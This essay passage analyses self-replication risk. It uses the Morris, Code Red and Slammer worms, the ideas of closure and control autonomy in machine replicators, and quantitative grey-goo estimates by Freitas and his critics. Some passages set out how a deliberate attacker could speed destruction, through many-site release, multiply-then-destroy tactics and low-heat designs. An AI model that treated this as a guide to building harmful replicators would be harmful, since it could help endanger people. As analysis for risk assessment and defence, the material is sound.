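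Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report that they already had the worm, so he had it copy itself anyway one in every seven times it got that response. He also expected copies to disappear whenever someone shut down a computer, which typically happened every week or two. The court found that he had underestimated how often a computer would be checked for an existing copy.

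Under the one-in-seven rule, a computer gains roughly one extra copy for every seven requests, so the rule could keep the copies few only if the computer received no more than a handful of requests between shutdowns. Spafford (1991) reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempted infections in seven and a half hours. If all of them had got through, the rule would have left about 32 extra copies there by morning.

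Spafford thought the ratio was probably the main cause of the overloading, but Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, found other flaws in the reconstructed code. A copy that lost the contest with another copy on the same machine carried on working for some time and might infect other machines before it quit. New copies also had no record of which computers their parents had infected, so they kept attacking the machines they had come from. Because of these flaws, a better ratio alone might not have kept the number of copies down.

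The worm spread to thousands of computers overnight. Congress's audit office put the reported total at up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers on the network (GAO 1989). At the University of Utah, an administrator named Jeff Forys killed the copies on the computer science department's central machine, but 21 minutes later new infections had overloaded it again. He shut it down, but half an hour later the load was even higher. He was killing copies continuously, but too small a fraction of them to get below the threshold.

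The defenders were quick by human standards. Programmers at Berkeley published interim steps to halt the spread within twelve hours of the discovery, and most sites were clear of the worm after two days. Brown and Duguid were right that people can use a network to distribute the cure for a program that spreads on it, but here the worm and the defence against it both slowed that distribution. A friend of Morris's at Harvard anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm in the early hours of 3 November. Seeley reports that the message took almost two days to arrive, because administrators had shut down a gateway on its route to keep the worm out. Sites that had disconnected as a quarantine also missed the early fixes.

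### Code Red

The first version of the Code Red worm, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, spread only linearly because of a programming error. Each copy worked, but all of them started their random choice of addresses from the same point and so tried the same addresses in the same order. Earlier copies had already tried most of those addresses, so new copies added almost nothing to the search and the worm's R was low.

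On 19 July someone released a version with the error corrected. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked it by watching a large block of unused internet addresses, where any attempt to connect was suspicious. The worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Growth was exponential from 11:00 to 16:30 Universal Time and peaked at more than 2,000 new infections a minute. It then slowed as vulnerable machines became scarce. At midnight the worm stopped spreading, as its author had programmed it to.

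Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic equation to the Code Red outbreak and estimated that each infected server initially found about 1.8 others per hour. That implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes, while a later paper on the Slammer worm gives 37 minutes for Code Red. Over the five and a half hours of exponential growth, a population that doubles every 23 minutes grows about 40 times more than one that doubles every 37. A small error in the doubling time can therefore cause a large error in the forecast size of an outbreak.

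The worm became active again on 1 August, and this time each infected server found only about 0.7 others per hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the meantime. But when Moore and colleagues probed a sample of the previously infected machines, they found that only about 32 per cent had been patched before the worm returned. Some owners may have disconnected their servers or blocked the traffic instead, which would slow the worm without being counted as a patch.

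Whatever the exact share of computers patched, the repairs slowed the second outbreak but did not stop it. The doubling time rose to about an hour, but the worm still reached roughly 275,000 computers by midnight. Each infected computer infected only 0.7 others an hour, but it stayed active for many hours, so R remained well above 1. The patched share rose to 64 per cent only after this second outbreak.

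Code Red also survived being erased from computers every day. It was stored only in working memory, so switching a computer off removed it. Moore and colleagues saw the number of infected machines fall each evening and climb again at about eight in the morning. They suspected that many were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. When switched back on, each computer was free of the worm but still vulnerable, and copies elsewhere in the world soon reinfected it.

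### Slammer

The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database software. The first technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. A fuller account, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), counted at least 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of its potential victims within ten minutes.

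Slammer spread quickly because it was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red had to open a connection to each address, so it spent most of its time waiting for replies. In the early phase, each copy of Slammer sent about 4,000 packets a second on average, and the fastest that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000.

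Slammer's spread followed the logistic curve closely at first and then fell behind it. After about three minutes the copies were together sending more than 55 million packets a second, and large parts of the network had no capacity for more. New copies had to share connections with old ones, so each addition contributed less. About 14,000 unhindered copies would have sent 55 million packets a second, and far more machines than that were eventually infected. On the logistic curve, a single copy that doubled every 8.5 seconds would have reached 90 per cent of 75,000 machines in under three minutes, but Slammer took longer because its own traffic had congested the network.

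Network operators began blocking the worm's packets within an hour. This was fast, and it was unusually easy because little legitimate traffic used the same channel. Blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. The table shows how little time defenders had. Its last column uses the rule of 1.44 doubling times to give the longest that an average copy could have stayed active without the outbreak growing.

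| Outbreak | Doubling time | Longest average active life for R to stay below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | About 23 minutes | About 33 minutes |
| Code Red, 1 August 2001 | About 1 hour | About 1 hour 25 minutes |
| Slammer, 25 January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | About 12 seconds |

A well-prepared team might conceivably meet the limit for Code Red, but no team of people could find and disable machines in twelve seconds. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic. Microsoft had also released a patch for the flaw months before, and every machine patched in advance reduced the worm's R without requiring a fast response.

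### Copies and harm

The equations above give the number of copies. Harm grows in proportion to that number only if each new copy does as much damage as the last.

At Utah in 1988, the harm at first lagged behind the number of copies, then caught up abruptly. Seeley's chronology uses the load average, which measures how many jobs are waiting for the processor. On the department's central machine it was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of evening. It reached 5 about half an hour after the infection, enough to slow the machine noticeably, and 7 after 50 minutes. Twenty minutes later it was 16. Five minutes after that, the machine had reached its limit of 100 running processes and was unusable, so further copies could do little more harm to it.

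The number of machines a worm infects is a poor guide to the harm it does. Slammer had no destructive instructions, but its traffic cut many sites off from the internet, disabled cash machines, led to cancelled flights and disrupted a data-entry system for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington. Code Red infected almost five times as many machines, but its direct damage to them was limited to a message on some web pages, although one estimate put the cost of dealing with it and its successors at more than $2.6 billion.

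Harm can also come long after the copying has finished. Code Red's author programmed it to spread until the 19th of the month and then attack the White House website. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm like Slammer could stop sending out copies once it had infected every vulnerable machine, then do damage later. They thought that if Slammer had spread for only ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and the owners of many infected machines might never have found out.

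The Morris worm apparently did no permanent damage, and its main harm was lost computing and staff time. GAO judged that, with a few changes, the program could have caused widespread damage or exposed private information. The altered worm could have spread to the same computers at the same speed and done far more harm on each.

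## What a replicator needs before it can spread without people

The growth equations assume that each copy can make another, but a bacterium in distilled water can't, and neither can a worm on an unplugged computer. Whether a replicator can spread without people depends on what starts the copying, how much it can supply of what it needs, and whether its surroundings contain the rest.

### Closure

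Closure is the share of its own needs that a replicator can supply. Those needs include materials, energy, parts and information, which covers both the instructions for making a copy and the control of the work. A 1980 NASA study, published as *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), examined whether an automated factory on the Moon could provide all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needed to operate.

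Engineers can check a factory for parts closure by imagining it taken apart and asking whether it could make every part. It must also make enough of each part, fast enough. Freitas and Merkle explain that full closure is hard to reach because each part the factory can't make requires another machine, which may itself contain parts the factory can't make. Microchips are the usual obstacle, since making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

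Designers often plan to ship in such awkward items, which they call vitamin parts. Studies of manufacturing in space, none of which involved replication, estimated that 90 to 96 per cent closure is attainable. Designers can also choose a design that needs fewer exotic ingredients. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) describes a lunar machine that is designed around materials found on the Moon and 3D-prints its major components.

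Suppose a factory has closure C, measured as a fraction of the mass of what it builds. Each tonne of product then needs 1 − C tonnes from outside, so a tonne of imports is enough for

A = 1/(1 − C)

tonnes of product. At 90 per cent closure a tonne of imports becomes ten tonnes, and at 96 per cent it becomes 25. This is a great saving on rocket freight, but it is not runaway growth. If Earth sends one tonne a month, the 96 per cent factory can add 25 tonnes a month and no more, however large it has become. The limit disappears only when C reaches 1 and the factory no longer needs the shipments.

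A single missing input can stop replication. The NASA study described a robot that is complete except for a fuse. Conveyor belts bring unfinished robots and fuses to a working robot, which puts a fuse into each unfinished one. Freitas and Merkle accept that this robot replicates, although it does almost none of the work. If its owners supply 500 fuses, it and its copies can complete at most 500 more robots, and if they withhold the fuses, it can complete none. The harm is therefore limited, as it is in an ordinary accident.

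Withholding an essential input could limit the spread of a machine that does nearly everything for itself. *To evolve or not to evolve* suggests that people on Earth could control self-replicating machines on the Moon by refusing to send them sodium and chlorine, which are scarce there. However, this would only prevent new copies. Existing machines could carry on until they break down or someone disables them.

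Making a replicator depend on an input it cannot produce prevents its spread only if its surroundings lack that input. Humans, unlike most other vertebrates, cannot make vitamin C, but this has not stopped us from spreading over most of the planet, because many common foods contain it. Freitas and Merkle call it the "fallacy of the substrate" to describe a replicator without specifying what it is given to work with.

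In the mid-1960s, the microbiologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria, a molecule 4,500 units long, in a test tube with a steady supply of its building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. The RNA no longer needed to make the enzyme or a viral coat, and the enzyme copied shorter molecules faster. Within seventy generations, strands of only 220 units had replaced all the others. They multiplied extremely fast in the tube but could not survive outside it. Freitas and Merkle note that evolution discards unneeded functions far more easily than it builds new ones, so a replicator that people keep well supplied may become more dependent on them.

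### Control autonomy and foraging

Control autonomy concerns who or what decides when a replicator copies itself. It can be absent even when closure is complete. The factories of the United States can together build more factories, which Freitas and Merkle treat as proof that full closure is possible, but people run those factories and decide whether to build more.

Designers can remove control autonomy by not storing the assembly instructions in the machine. In the broadcast architecture, a central computer sends instructions one at a time, such as an order to pick up a part or move an arm. Each machine carries out the instruction at once and stores nothing. After enough steps, the first machine has assembled a second, which can follow the same broadcast. Freitas and Merkle point out that the machines cannot function on their own, so they stop copying themselves when the broadcast stops.

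Replicators that depend on outside supplies can still multiply exponentially. In a scheme called exponential assembly, tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, and their number repeatedly doubles. But Freitas and Merkle explain that the arms need ready-made parts, outside power and signals from a computer. Exponential growth alone therefore does not make a replicator uncontrollable.

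Making machines depend on a continuous broadcast in order to copy is safer than giving them an off switch, because they stop copying if the link breaks. An off switch works only if the signal reaches every copy and every copy responds, and the instructions for stopping the Morris worm took almost two days to get through.

A built-in counter could also end each line of descent after a fixed number of generations. Freitas and Merkle caution that this does not limit the population unless the number of offspring per machine is limited too. If each machine can make at most two offspring and the line ends after ten generations, one machine can have at most 2,046 descendants. With no cap on offspring, a single generation can be as large as the materials allow.

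A foraging replicator takes its materials and energy from an environment that nobody has prepared for it. A dandelion forages, but a hothouse orchid in Norway does not, because someone has to water it and keep it warm. The table compares five replicators or near-replicators on all three scales.

| Example | Closure | What starts each copy | Where the inputs come from | Can it spread without people? |
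|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild bacterium | Builds all its own parts from nutrients | Its own chemistry | Its surroundings | Yes, where conditions suit it |
| Laboratory strain that needs a supplied nutrient | Complete except for that nutrient | Its own chemistry | Its surroundings and its keepers | Only where it finds the nutrient |
| Desktop machine that prints most of its own parts | Lacks motors, chips and the ability to assemble itself | A person | Bought parts, plastic and mains power | No |
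| Nanofactory fed refined chemicals | Depends on the design, but cannot make its feedstock | A person | Canisters of purified chemicals | No |
| Computer worm | Complete for instructions, none for hardware | Its own program | Computers that people built and keep running | Yes, while vulnerable computers remain connected |

A replicator can spread without people if it can make or find every vital input and nobody has to approve the next copy. A high closure score is therefore a poor measure of danger. The desktop printer makes most of its parts, but its owner has to buy the rest and assemble the machine. The worm can spread without making any hardware because the hardware it needs is already running all over the world.

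Of the harmless cases, the laboratory strain is the closest to a dangerous one, since it is a working bacterium with one ability removed. Its safety depends heavily on which nutrient it needs. If it needs an ordinary amino acid, it may find it in rotting food or an animal's gut. Making the strain depend on a compound that does not occur in nature is a better safeguard.

Bacteria evolve, so a strain might also regain the ability its designers took away. Kunjapur, Napolitano and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution*, found that an engineered dependence of this kind lasted through continuous evolution and when the bacteria grew alongside mammalian cells. But a large release would contain many more cells than a laboratory culture, and one escaped mutant could start a new population. Some designers therefore combine several safeguards. *Auxotrophy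 to Xeno-DNA* proposes deleting three genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli* to create such dependencies, then adding self-destruction systems and physical containment.

### The Foresight Institute's two factories

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded in 1986 to study nanotechnology's consequences, has published an argument that self-replication is a poor test of risk. The argument compares two versions of a nanofactory, a proposed desktop machine that would build products from molecules. Nobody has built a nanofactory, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found little consensus on whether such manufacturing is feasible.

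Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* describes two factories that can make the same range of products. One takes in canisters of acetylene, turns the gas into tiny standard blocks, and assembles the blocks into products. The other takes in cassettes of ready-made blocks and only assembles them, which is perhaps a tenth of the work.

The block-fed factory is simpler and could easily copy itself. It only has to put blocks together, and a designer could probably make such a machine entirely out of blocks. The acetylene-fed factory would need perhaps a hundred times as much machinery to build its own block-making equipment. It could make a block-fed factory, but neither could make an acetylene-fed one.

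According to the article, the acetylene-fed factory, which cannot copy itself, would be the more useful of the two to a government trying to develop its own advanced nanotechnology. The article concludes that self-replication is essentially worthless as a criterion for judging the risk of either accidents or abuse.

The example shows that asking only whether a machine can replicate itself is a poor way to classify it. The block-fed factory counts as self-replicating only because another machine has already done most of the manufacturing by making the blocks. Someone who stole one of each factory would have a steady supply of blocks, but the number of block-fed factories could not keep doubling, because it could grow only as fast as the acetylene-fed factory made blocks.

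The example does not fully support the conclusion about accidents. Both factories need feedstock that someone has to buy, so neither could run away. The comparison is about what a hostile government could do with a captured machine, which is a question of access. To show that replication is irrelevant to accidents, the article would have to consider a machine that gathers its own feedstock, and argue that its escape would be no worse than the loss of an ordinary factory.

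### Leaving functions out

Drexler's early designs for nanotechnology relied on small self-replicating machines, somewhat like bacteria in a vat. In 2004 he and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that the industry would not need them. Freitas and Merkle quote the paper's main claim that nanofactories could be highly productive without being able to move about, use natural resources or mutate step by step.

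In such a factory, the tiny devices that do the building are fixed in place. They receive purified chemicals, power and instructions from the larger machine, and do nothing outside it. The factory might still build a second one, and the two might build two more, which is the "exponential manufacturing" of the title. But each doubling would require an order from the owner and another delivery of chemicals.

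Drexler (2004) argues in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that manufacturers would have no incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires, because machines that do not replicate by themselves would be simpler and more efficient. He also wrote that he should have described desktop factories sooner, to displace the popular image of swarming nanobugs.

Phoenix and Drexler used the term "autoproductive" for a system that can produce a duplicate of itself only with substantial outside help. Similarly, a blacksmith can use a set of tools to make a duplicate set, but the tools do nothing without the smith's skill and muscle. They held that exponential manufacturing would be safe if people used only autoproductive systems that lacked functions needed for self-replication.

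Freitas and Merkle disliked the word because "auto-" normally means "self", which suggests the opposite of what Phoenix and Drexler meant. They proposed "auxilioproductive", from the Latin for help, and pointed out that engineers already had names for machines that depend on outside control or supplied parts. They would call such a machine a replicator with incomplete closure, while Phoenix and Drexler would not call it self-replicating. The two pairs disagree about terminology but recommend much the same designs.

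The strength of this protection depends on how many functions are missing. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which listed five abilities that a nanomachine would need before it could turn living matter into grey goo:

- mobility, to travel through its environment;
- a shell, to keep out ultraviolet light and damaging chemicals;
- control, meaning a full set of blueprints and a computer to interpret them;
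- metabolism, to break down whatever it meets into simple feedstock;
- fabrication, to turn the feedstock into working parts.

The building devices in a nanofactory have only the last of these. A fault would have to supply the other four, and the result would have to be small enough to escape notice. Foresight Institute's *Replicating nanofactories redux* compares accidentally adapting an assembler to the wild with accidentally fixing a car so that it forages for tree sap. The comparison is persuasive for a factory bolted to a desk but much weaker for a laboratory bacterium that lacks a single nutrient, because the bacterium can already do everything else.

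### Adding the functions back

Someone else could add the abilities that designers leave out. Freitas and Merkle accept that foraging nanomachines may be inefficient and unnecessary, but argue that this does not mean nobody will build them. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw no risk of accidental grey goo, but thought that someone might deliberately combine the five abilities. It gave blackmail as a possible motive and also warned about irresponsible hobbyists, since many people had released computer viruses and worms.

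The history of worms weakens Drexler's economic argument. A lack of profit can keep an entire industry away from a dangerous design without deterring every individual. Robert Morris, a graduate student acting alone, had no commercial reason to release his worm. However, one person with a computer can write a worm, while a foraging nanomachine would require engineering that no one has yet managed.

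There may also be respectable motives for developing the missing functions. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* recounts a dinner conversation in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that the move away from such assemblers was largely political. He thought people would still need them as a defence against hostile ones. If he is right, even cautious governments might want to develop these functions.

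Some omissions would be easier to reverse than others. An attacker could defeat the broadcast architecture by recording the instructions and attaching a small computer that plays them back. The attacker would have to invent a lot of new chemistry to give a factory a metabolism that can digest wood or soil. Drexler did not think leaving functions out solved the problem of misuse. He wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies, and that a better name for grey goo would have been "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

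### Whether a foraging replicator needs intelligence

Another argument against grey goo is that a machine able to forage anywhere would need considerable intelligence. It would have to find, identify and refine raw materials, then make them into parts. If its usual materials were missing, it would have to redesign itself to use others. It would also face people trying to destroy it. If only an advanced AI could do all this, the danger comes from the AI, and making AI safe would also deal with grey goo.

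A replicator can forage without any intelligence, as bacteria do in soil, seawater and intestines. *E. coli* swims straight for a moment, then tumbles to face a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so on average it drifts towards the source. It also turns on its genes for digesting milk sugar when that sugar is present and a better one is not. These fixed chemical responses are enough to keep it alive in places that change from hour to hour.

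But no single species of bacterium can live everywhere. Freitas and Merkle cite *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which causes a disease like pneumonia and can survive almost nowhere but the airways. Life covers the planet with a great many species, most of them suited to a narrow range of conditions. The argument from intelligence may therefore be right about a machine that could consume anything, but a replicator could do enormous damage by consuming only a few materials that are common over large areas.

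A replicator that forages without intelligence can spread only as far as its scarcest vital input allows. A machine that needed only carbon dioxide, water and sunlight would have little searching to do, because these are common almost everywhere. But even algae also need nitrogen, phosphorus and traces of iron, and a shortage of one of these limits their growth over much of the ocean.

Designing the machine could still take great intelligence. Natural selection needed billions of years to produce modern bacteria. But the finished machine need not have that intelligence. Writing a computer worm requires understanding a security flaw, but the worm only repeats the same attack on one address after another.

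The argument is most plausible when people fight back. Defenders can study a machine that follows fixed rules, find a weakness and use it against every copy. This takes time, and a fast replicator may spread before they finish. The Slammer worm had no intelligence, but it spread too fast for anyone to stop it. A replicator that has to build physical parts would be much slower, but it could adapt without thinking if its copies mutated, as bacteria do when they evolve resistance to antibiotics. If its designers prevented mutation, every copy would keep the same weaknesses, so a defence that worked once would keep working.

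## Grey goo: the nanotechnology case tested with numbers

Grey goo, a mass of self-replicating nanomachines, is the most famous hypothetical case of runaway replication. Several people have calculated how fast the nanomachines could spread, and their results depend heavily on what they assume about heat, movement and raw materials.

### Drexler's scenario

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Freitas and Merkle quote his estimate that its robot arms, instruction-tape reader and simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms in total, which he raised to a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in a thousand seconds, and its descendants would together weigh a ton in less than a day.

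Drexler then imagined replicators outside the bottle. Artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and replace them with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He warned that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

The estimate of a thousand seconds covers only assembly from chemicals supplied in the bottle. In the wild, the machine would first have to break down leaves, wood and soil. The scenario therefore assumes that the machine can digest almost anything without slowing down much and can travel quickly. It also assumes that nobody has prepared a defence, a condition Drexler stated himself.

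### Two or three hours without limits

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to quantify the scenario. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for the eating of an ecosystem. He doubted that a machine able to do this could arise by accident, because designing one would take long, deliberate effort, but he wanted to know how fast it could work if someone built it.

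Freitas first estimated how much living matter the nanomachines could consume. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10^15 kg of carbon, which makes up 23 per cent of their mass, so all life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kg. The nanomachines he considered consist largely of diamond-like carbon, and would weigh about 1.2 × 10^15 kg in total if they used all the carbon in living things. Rock would be a poor substitute for living matter as a source of carbon and energy, since it contains roughly a thousandth as much carbon per kilogram and little usable energy.

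He put the smallest plausible replicator at 70 million atoms, or about 1.7 × 10^-18 kg, which is close to the estimated mass of the smallest cell that could live independently. Such a machine might copy itself in about 100 seconds. If M0 is the starting mass and τ the replication time, the mass after t seconds is

M(t) = M0 × e^(t/τ)

The number e, about 2.72, appears because Freitas assumed the fastest possible growth, in which every new part starts work as soon as it is finished. Growth then compounds continuously, like interest added at every instant instead of once a year. The mass grows 2.72-fold in each replication time, compared with twofold for ordinary copying.

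The final mass is about 7 × 10^32 times the starting mass. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 76, so conversion takes 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

A partly built replicator is rarely much use, and Freitas acknowledged that most practical designs would have to finish each copy before that copy began work. Growth then follows powers of 2 instead of powers of e, and the same increase takes about 109 doublings, or three hours at 100 seconds each. Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* repeats an estimate of three or four hours for the entire biosphere. At Drexler's slower rate of 1,000 seconds a copy, 109 doublings take about 30 hours.

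Because the growth is exponential, the starting mass hardly matters, and a first replicator a thousand times heavier would need only ten fewer doublings. Freitas also considered a replication time of one second, which would cut the total to 76 seconds. He thought this was probably unachievable, because arms moving that fast would produce far more heat and nanomachines make more errors when hot. In one example, a tiny force sensor gives a false reading 0.2 per cent of the time at 300 kelvin (27°C) and 16 per cent at 1,000 kelvin.

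### Travel and scarce elements

The formula assumes that every replicator always has raw material within reach. However, replicators released at a single site can reach new material only as fast as the outer edge of the converted area advances.

Freitas set the machines' top speed at about 10 metres a second, roughly the average speed of the wind. The far side of the Earth is 20,000 km away, so machines released in one place would take more than three weeks to reach it, however fast they copied themselves.

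An attacker could remove most of this delay by releasing replicators in many places. The travel time falls with the square root of the number of sites, because each population only has to spread until it meets its neighbours. Freitas calculated that 100 evenly spaced sites would reduce it to about three days, 10,000 sites to six hours and a million sites to 40 minutes. The essay *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* describes an attack in which the replicators spread out first and multiply later. Fifty doublings, taking about 90 minutes, would then turn each one into a thousand trillion. Travel time would therefore limit an accident in one laboratory much more than a planned attack.

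Replicators also need elements other than carbon. Freitas compared the composition of several published nanomachine designs with that of the human body, which he used to represent living matter. The worst shortage was of sulphur, which made up between 3.65 and 7.98 per cent of the designs by weight but only about 0.2 per cent of the body. A machine that had to gather its sulphur from living things would take 19 to 41 times as long to copy itself. At the upper end, a replication time of 100 seconds becomes more than an hour, and 109 doublings take about five days.

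A shortage of sulphur would also limit the total mass of replicators. Living matter contains only enough sulphur for replicators weighing about 2.5 to 5 per cent as much as itself, and the machines would have to get any more from soil or rock. But these figures are for early designs, and an engineer who wanted to build a destructive replicator would look for a design that needed less.

### Waste heat

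Freitas considered heat the most restrictive physical limit. He used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat, unless the designers made efficiency a priority. Burning three litres of petrol releases about as much. If replicators converted the biosphere in hours, the heat would destroy their food. Water boils at 100°C, which would rule out chemistry in solution, and wood can catch fire at a little over 200°C.

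The replicators would be sitting on vegetation and releasing heat into the air, which conducts it badly. Freitas estimated that the temperature difference across a centimetre of still air would be about 7,000 degrees if they consumed the biosphere in about three hours, and about 4 degrees if they took six months. If the heat spread evenly through the oceans instead, the water would warm by only about a hundredth of a degree.

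The Earth as a whole can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates is

P = 4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴

Here R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a physical constant. The factor ε measures how well the surface radiates, and Freitas set it at 0.97. He left out the greenhouse effect. With sunlight as the only source of heat, this simplified Earth settles at 281 kelvin, or 8°C. If it warms by 4 degrees, it radiates about 10^16 watts more than it receives from the sun. Replicators cannot release heat faster than that without warming it by more than 4 degrees.

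Most of the heat comes at the end, because the last doubling produces as many machines as all the earlier ones together. If that doubling releases E joules, the shortest time it can take is

t = E / (4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴ − P_sun)

where P_sun is the heat from sunlight. Freitas's results for three temperatures show how much depends on the machines' efficiency.

| Mean surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
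|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (a rise of 4°C) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas's best-known conclusion, that spread slow enough to add only about 4°C would take some 20 months, comes from the top left figure. He put the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements near 4°C. Faster replicators would produce more heat, so people would notice them sooner. He estimated that living things could replace losses of 0.4 to 10 per cent of their total mass a year, so much slower replicators would have trouble keeping ahead of new plant growth.

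In his analysis, the population at first multiplies as fast as the machines can copy themselves. Once it reaches the heat limit, total production cannot rise, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the machines copy themselves in 100 seconds and warm the Earth to no more than 27°C, they reach the limit when they weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of living matter. The remaining 17 or so doublings then take about seven months.

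The figure of 20 months covers only the last doubling. Each doubling in the heat-limited phase takes twice as long as the one before, so the whole phase lasts about twice that, or a little over three years.

The other correction is larger and shortens the time. In the table, the last doubling alone releases 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter on Earth, or 5 × 10^23 joules. But Freitas had already calculated that the carbon supply allows only 1.2 × 10^15 kg of replicators. Building all of them at 100 MJ/kg would release about 1.2 × 10^23 joules, close to his estimate of the energy released by burning the entire biosphere. The Earth could radiate that much extra heat in four to five months if it warmed by 4°C, or in about four weeks if it warmed to 27°C.

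### Cases that heat does not cover

Replicators that live on sunlight add little heat, because the Earth absorbs most of that sunlight anyway. Freitas considered airborne machines, which he called grey dust, that would take carbon from carbon dioxide in the air. They would be very hard to design, because they would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and would need a graphite shield against ultraviolet light. He estimated that the smallest practical ones would copy themselves in about 46 minutes.

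Ignoring travel time, a single machine of this kind could within two days have enough descendants to cover the sky. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect them when they had covered about 1 per cent of it, three and a half hours before they covered the rest. After that they would shade one another, and growth would no longer be exponential.

Freitas proposed to clear grey dust from the air with non-replicating nanorobots carrying fine nets, launched from a million sites. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, so an alarm at 1 per cent would come too late to keep the sky clear. He hoped that better dust counters could give the alarm far earlier, and he expected the defenders to catch up once the dust had stopped growing exponentially. But his figures for grey dust allow much less warning than his conclusion about heat suggests.

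He also examined replicators that grow on the sea floor or on bare rock before attacking life on land. Those on rock would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of living things, even with ideal distribution and 30 per cent efficient solar collectors. For the near term, he worried more about simple replicators that feed on one uniform material, such as the asphalt on roads or the rubber in tyres. The world's asphalt weighs only about 0.6 per cent as much as its living matter, but such a replicator would not need to digest anything else, and vehicles would spread it.

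### Finney and McCluskey

Within weeks, the programmer Hal Finney posted a critique, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), to an email list. He welcomed the numbers but thought the conclusion far too reassuring. He called the 20-month case absurd because its replicators try to take over the biosphere unnoticed. He argued that people would see the destruction long before they measured a change in the climate, and that replicators that didn't need to hide could spread faster.

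Finney also questioned the figure of 100 MJ/kg. The time spent at the heat limit is proportional to the heat released per kilogram, so at 10 MJ/kg the seven-month case would take about three weeks. Replicators meant to spread unnoticed would presumably waste as little energy as possible. Freitas's paper puts the heat from plants at 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they take up, and Drexler thought 0.1 MJ/kg might be possible in theory.

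Freitas used the higher figure because he expected early nanomachines to be wasteful, especially ones complicated enough to digest every kind of living matter, and because nobody had a design that came anywhere near 0.1 MJ/kg. Finney went too far in suggesting that efficient machines might finish in 76 seconds, because that figure leaves out heat. But Freitas's assumption covers only early machines, so it does not show that later ones would be slow.

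In *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, Peter McCluskey (2000) pointed out that replicators could destroy the biosphere without converting all of it. He imagined a replicator that turns a tenth of the matter it meets into copies and stores the rest in a "stomach". Everything in its path would die, but most of the heat would be released later or not at all. He estimated that destruction could then spread about ten times faster than Freitas's analysis suggests. He argued that the relevant quantity is the least energy needed to disable living things. He also suggested that replicators might move heat away from the advancing edge, into areas where they had already consumed everything.

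Together, the two objections nearly remove the heat limit. Turning a tenth of all living matter into replicators at 10 MJ/kg would release about 5 × 10^21 joules. An Earth warmed to 27°C could radiate that much heat in little more than a day. Replicators from a single site would still need about three weeks to spread on the wind, although aircraft could carry some faster.

Freitas had considered a similar attack, which he called the build/destroy strategy. Replicators multiply quietly to a critical number, then stop copying themselves and only destroy. He thought defenders would have the advantage during the first phase because they could stockpile machines in advance, those machines would not have to copy themselves, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one. If disabling a replicator takes a tenth as long as making one, defending machines with a tenth of the replicators'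 total mass can stop the population from growing. Once the destruction begins, only the advantage of having stockpiled machines remains fully effective.

The defenders would first have to find the replicators. Freitas sketched a system of about 10^21 nanorobots that would enter and inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. They would occupy only about 1,000 cubic metres in total and use about 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large power stations. Finney objected that this system would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas expected the system to defeat replicators less efficient than green plants. Someone might release grey goo long before anyone could build the defence. Freitas and Merkle report that Joy objected for a different reason, calling the defence "outlandishly dangerous".

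Both critics also disagreed that detection is the hard part. McCluskey noted that AIDS, wildfires and military invasions can do great damage even when people detect them early.

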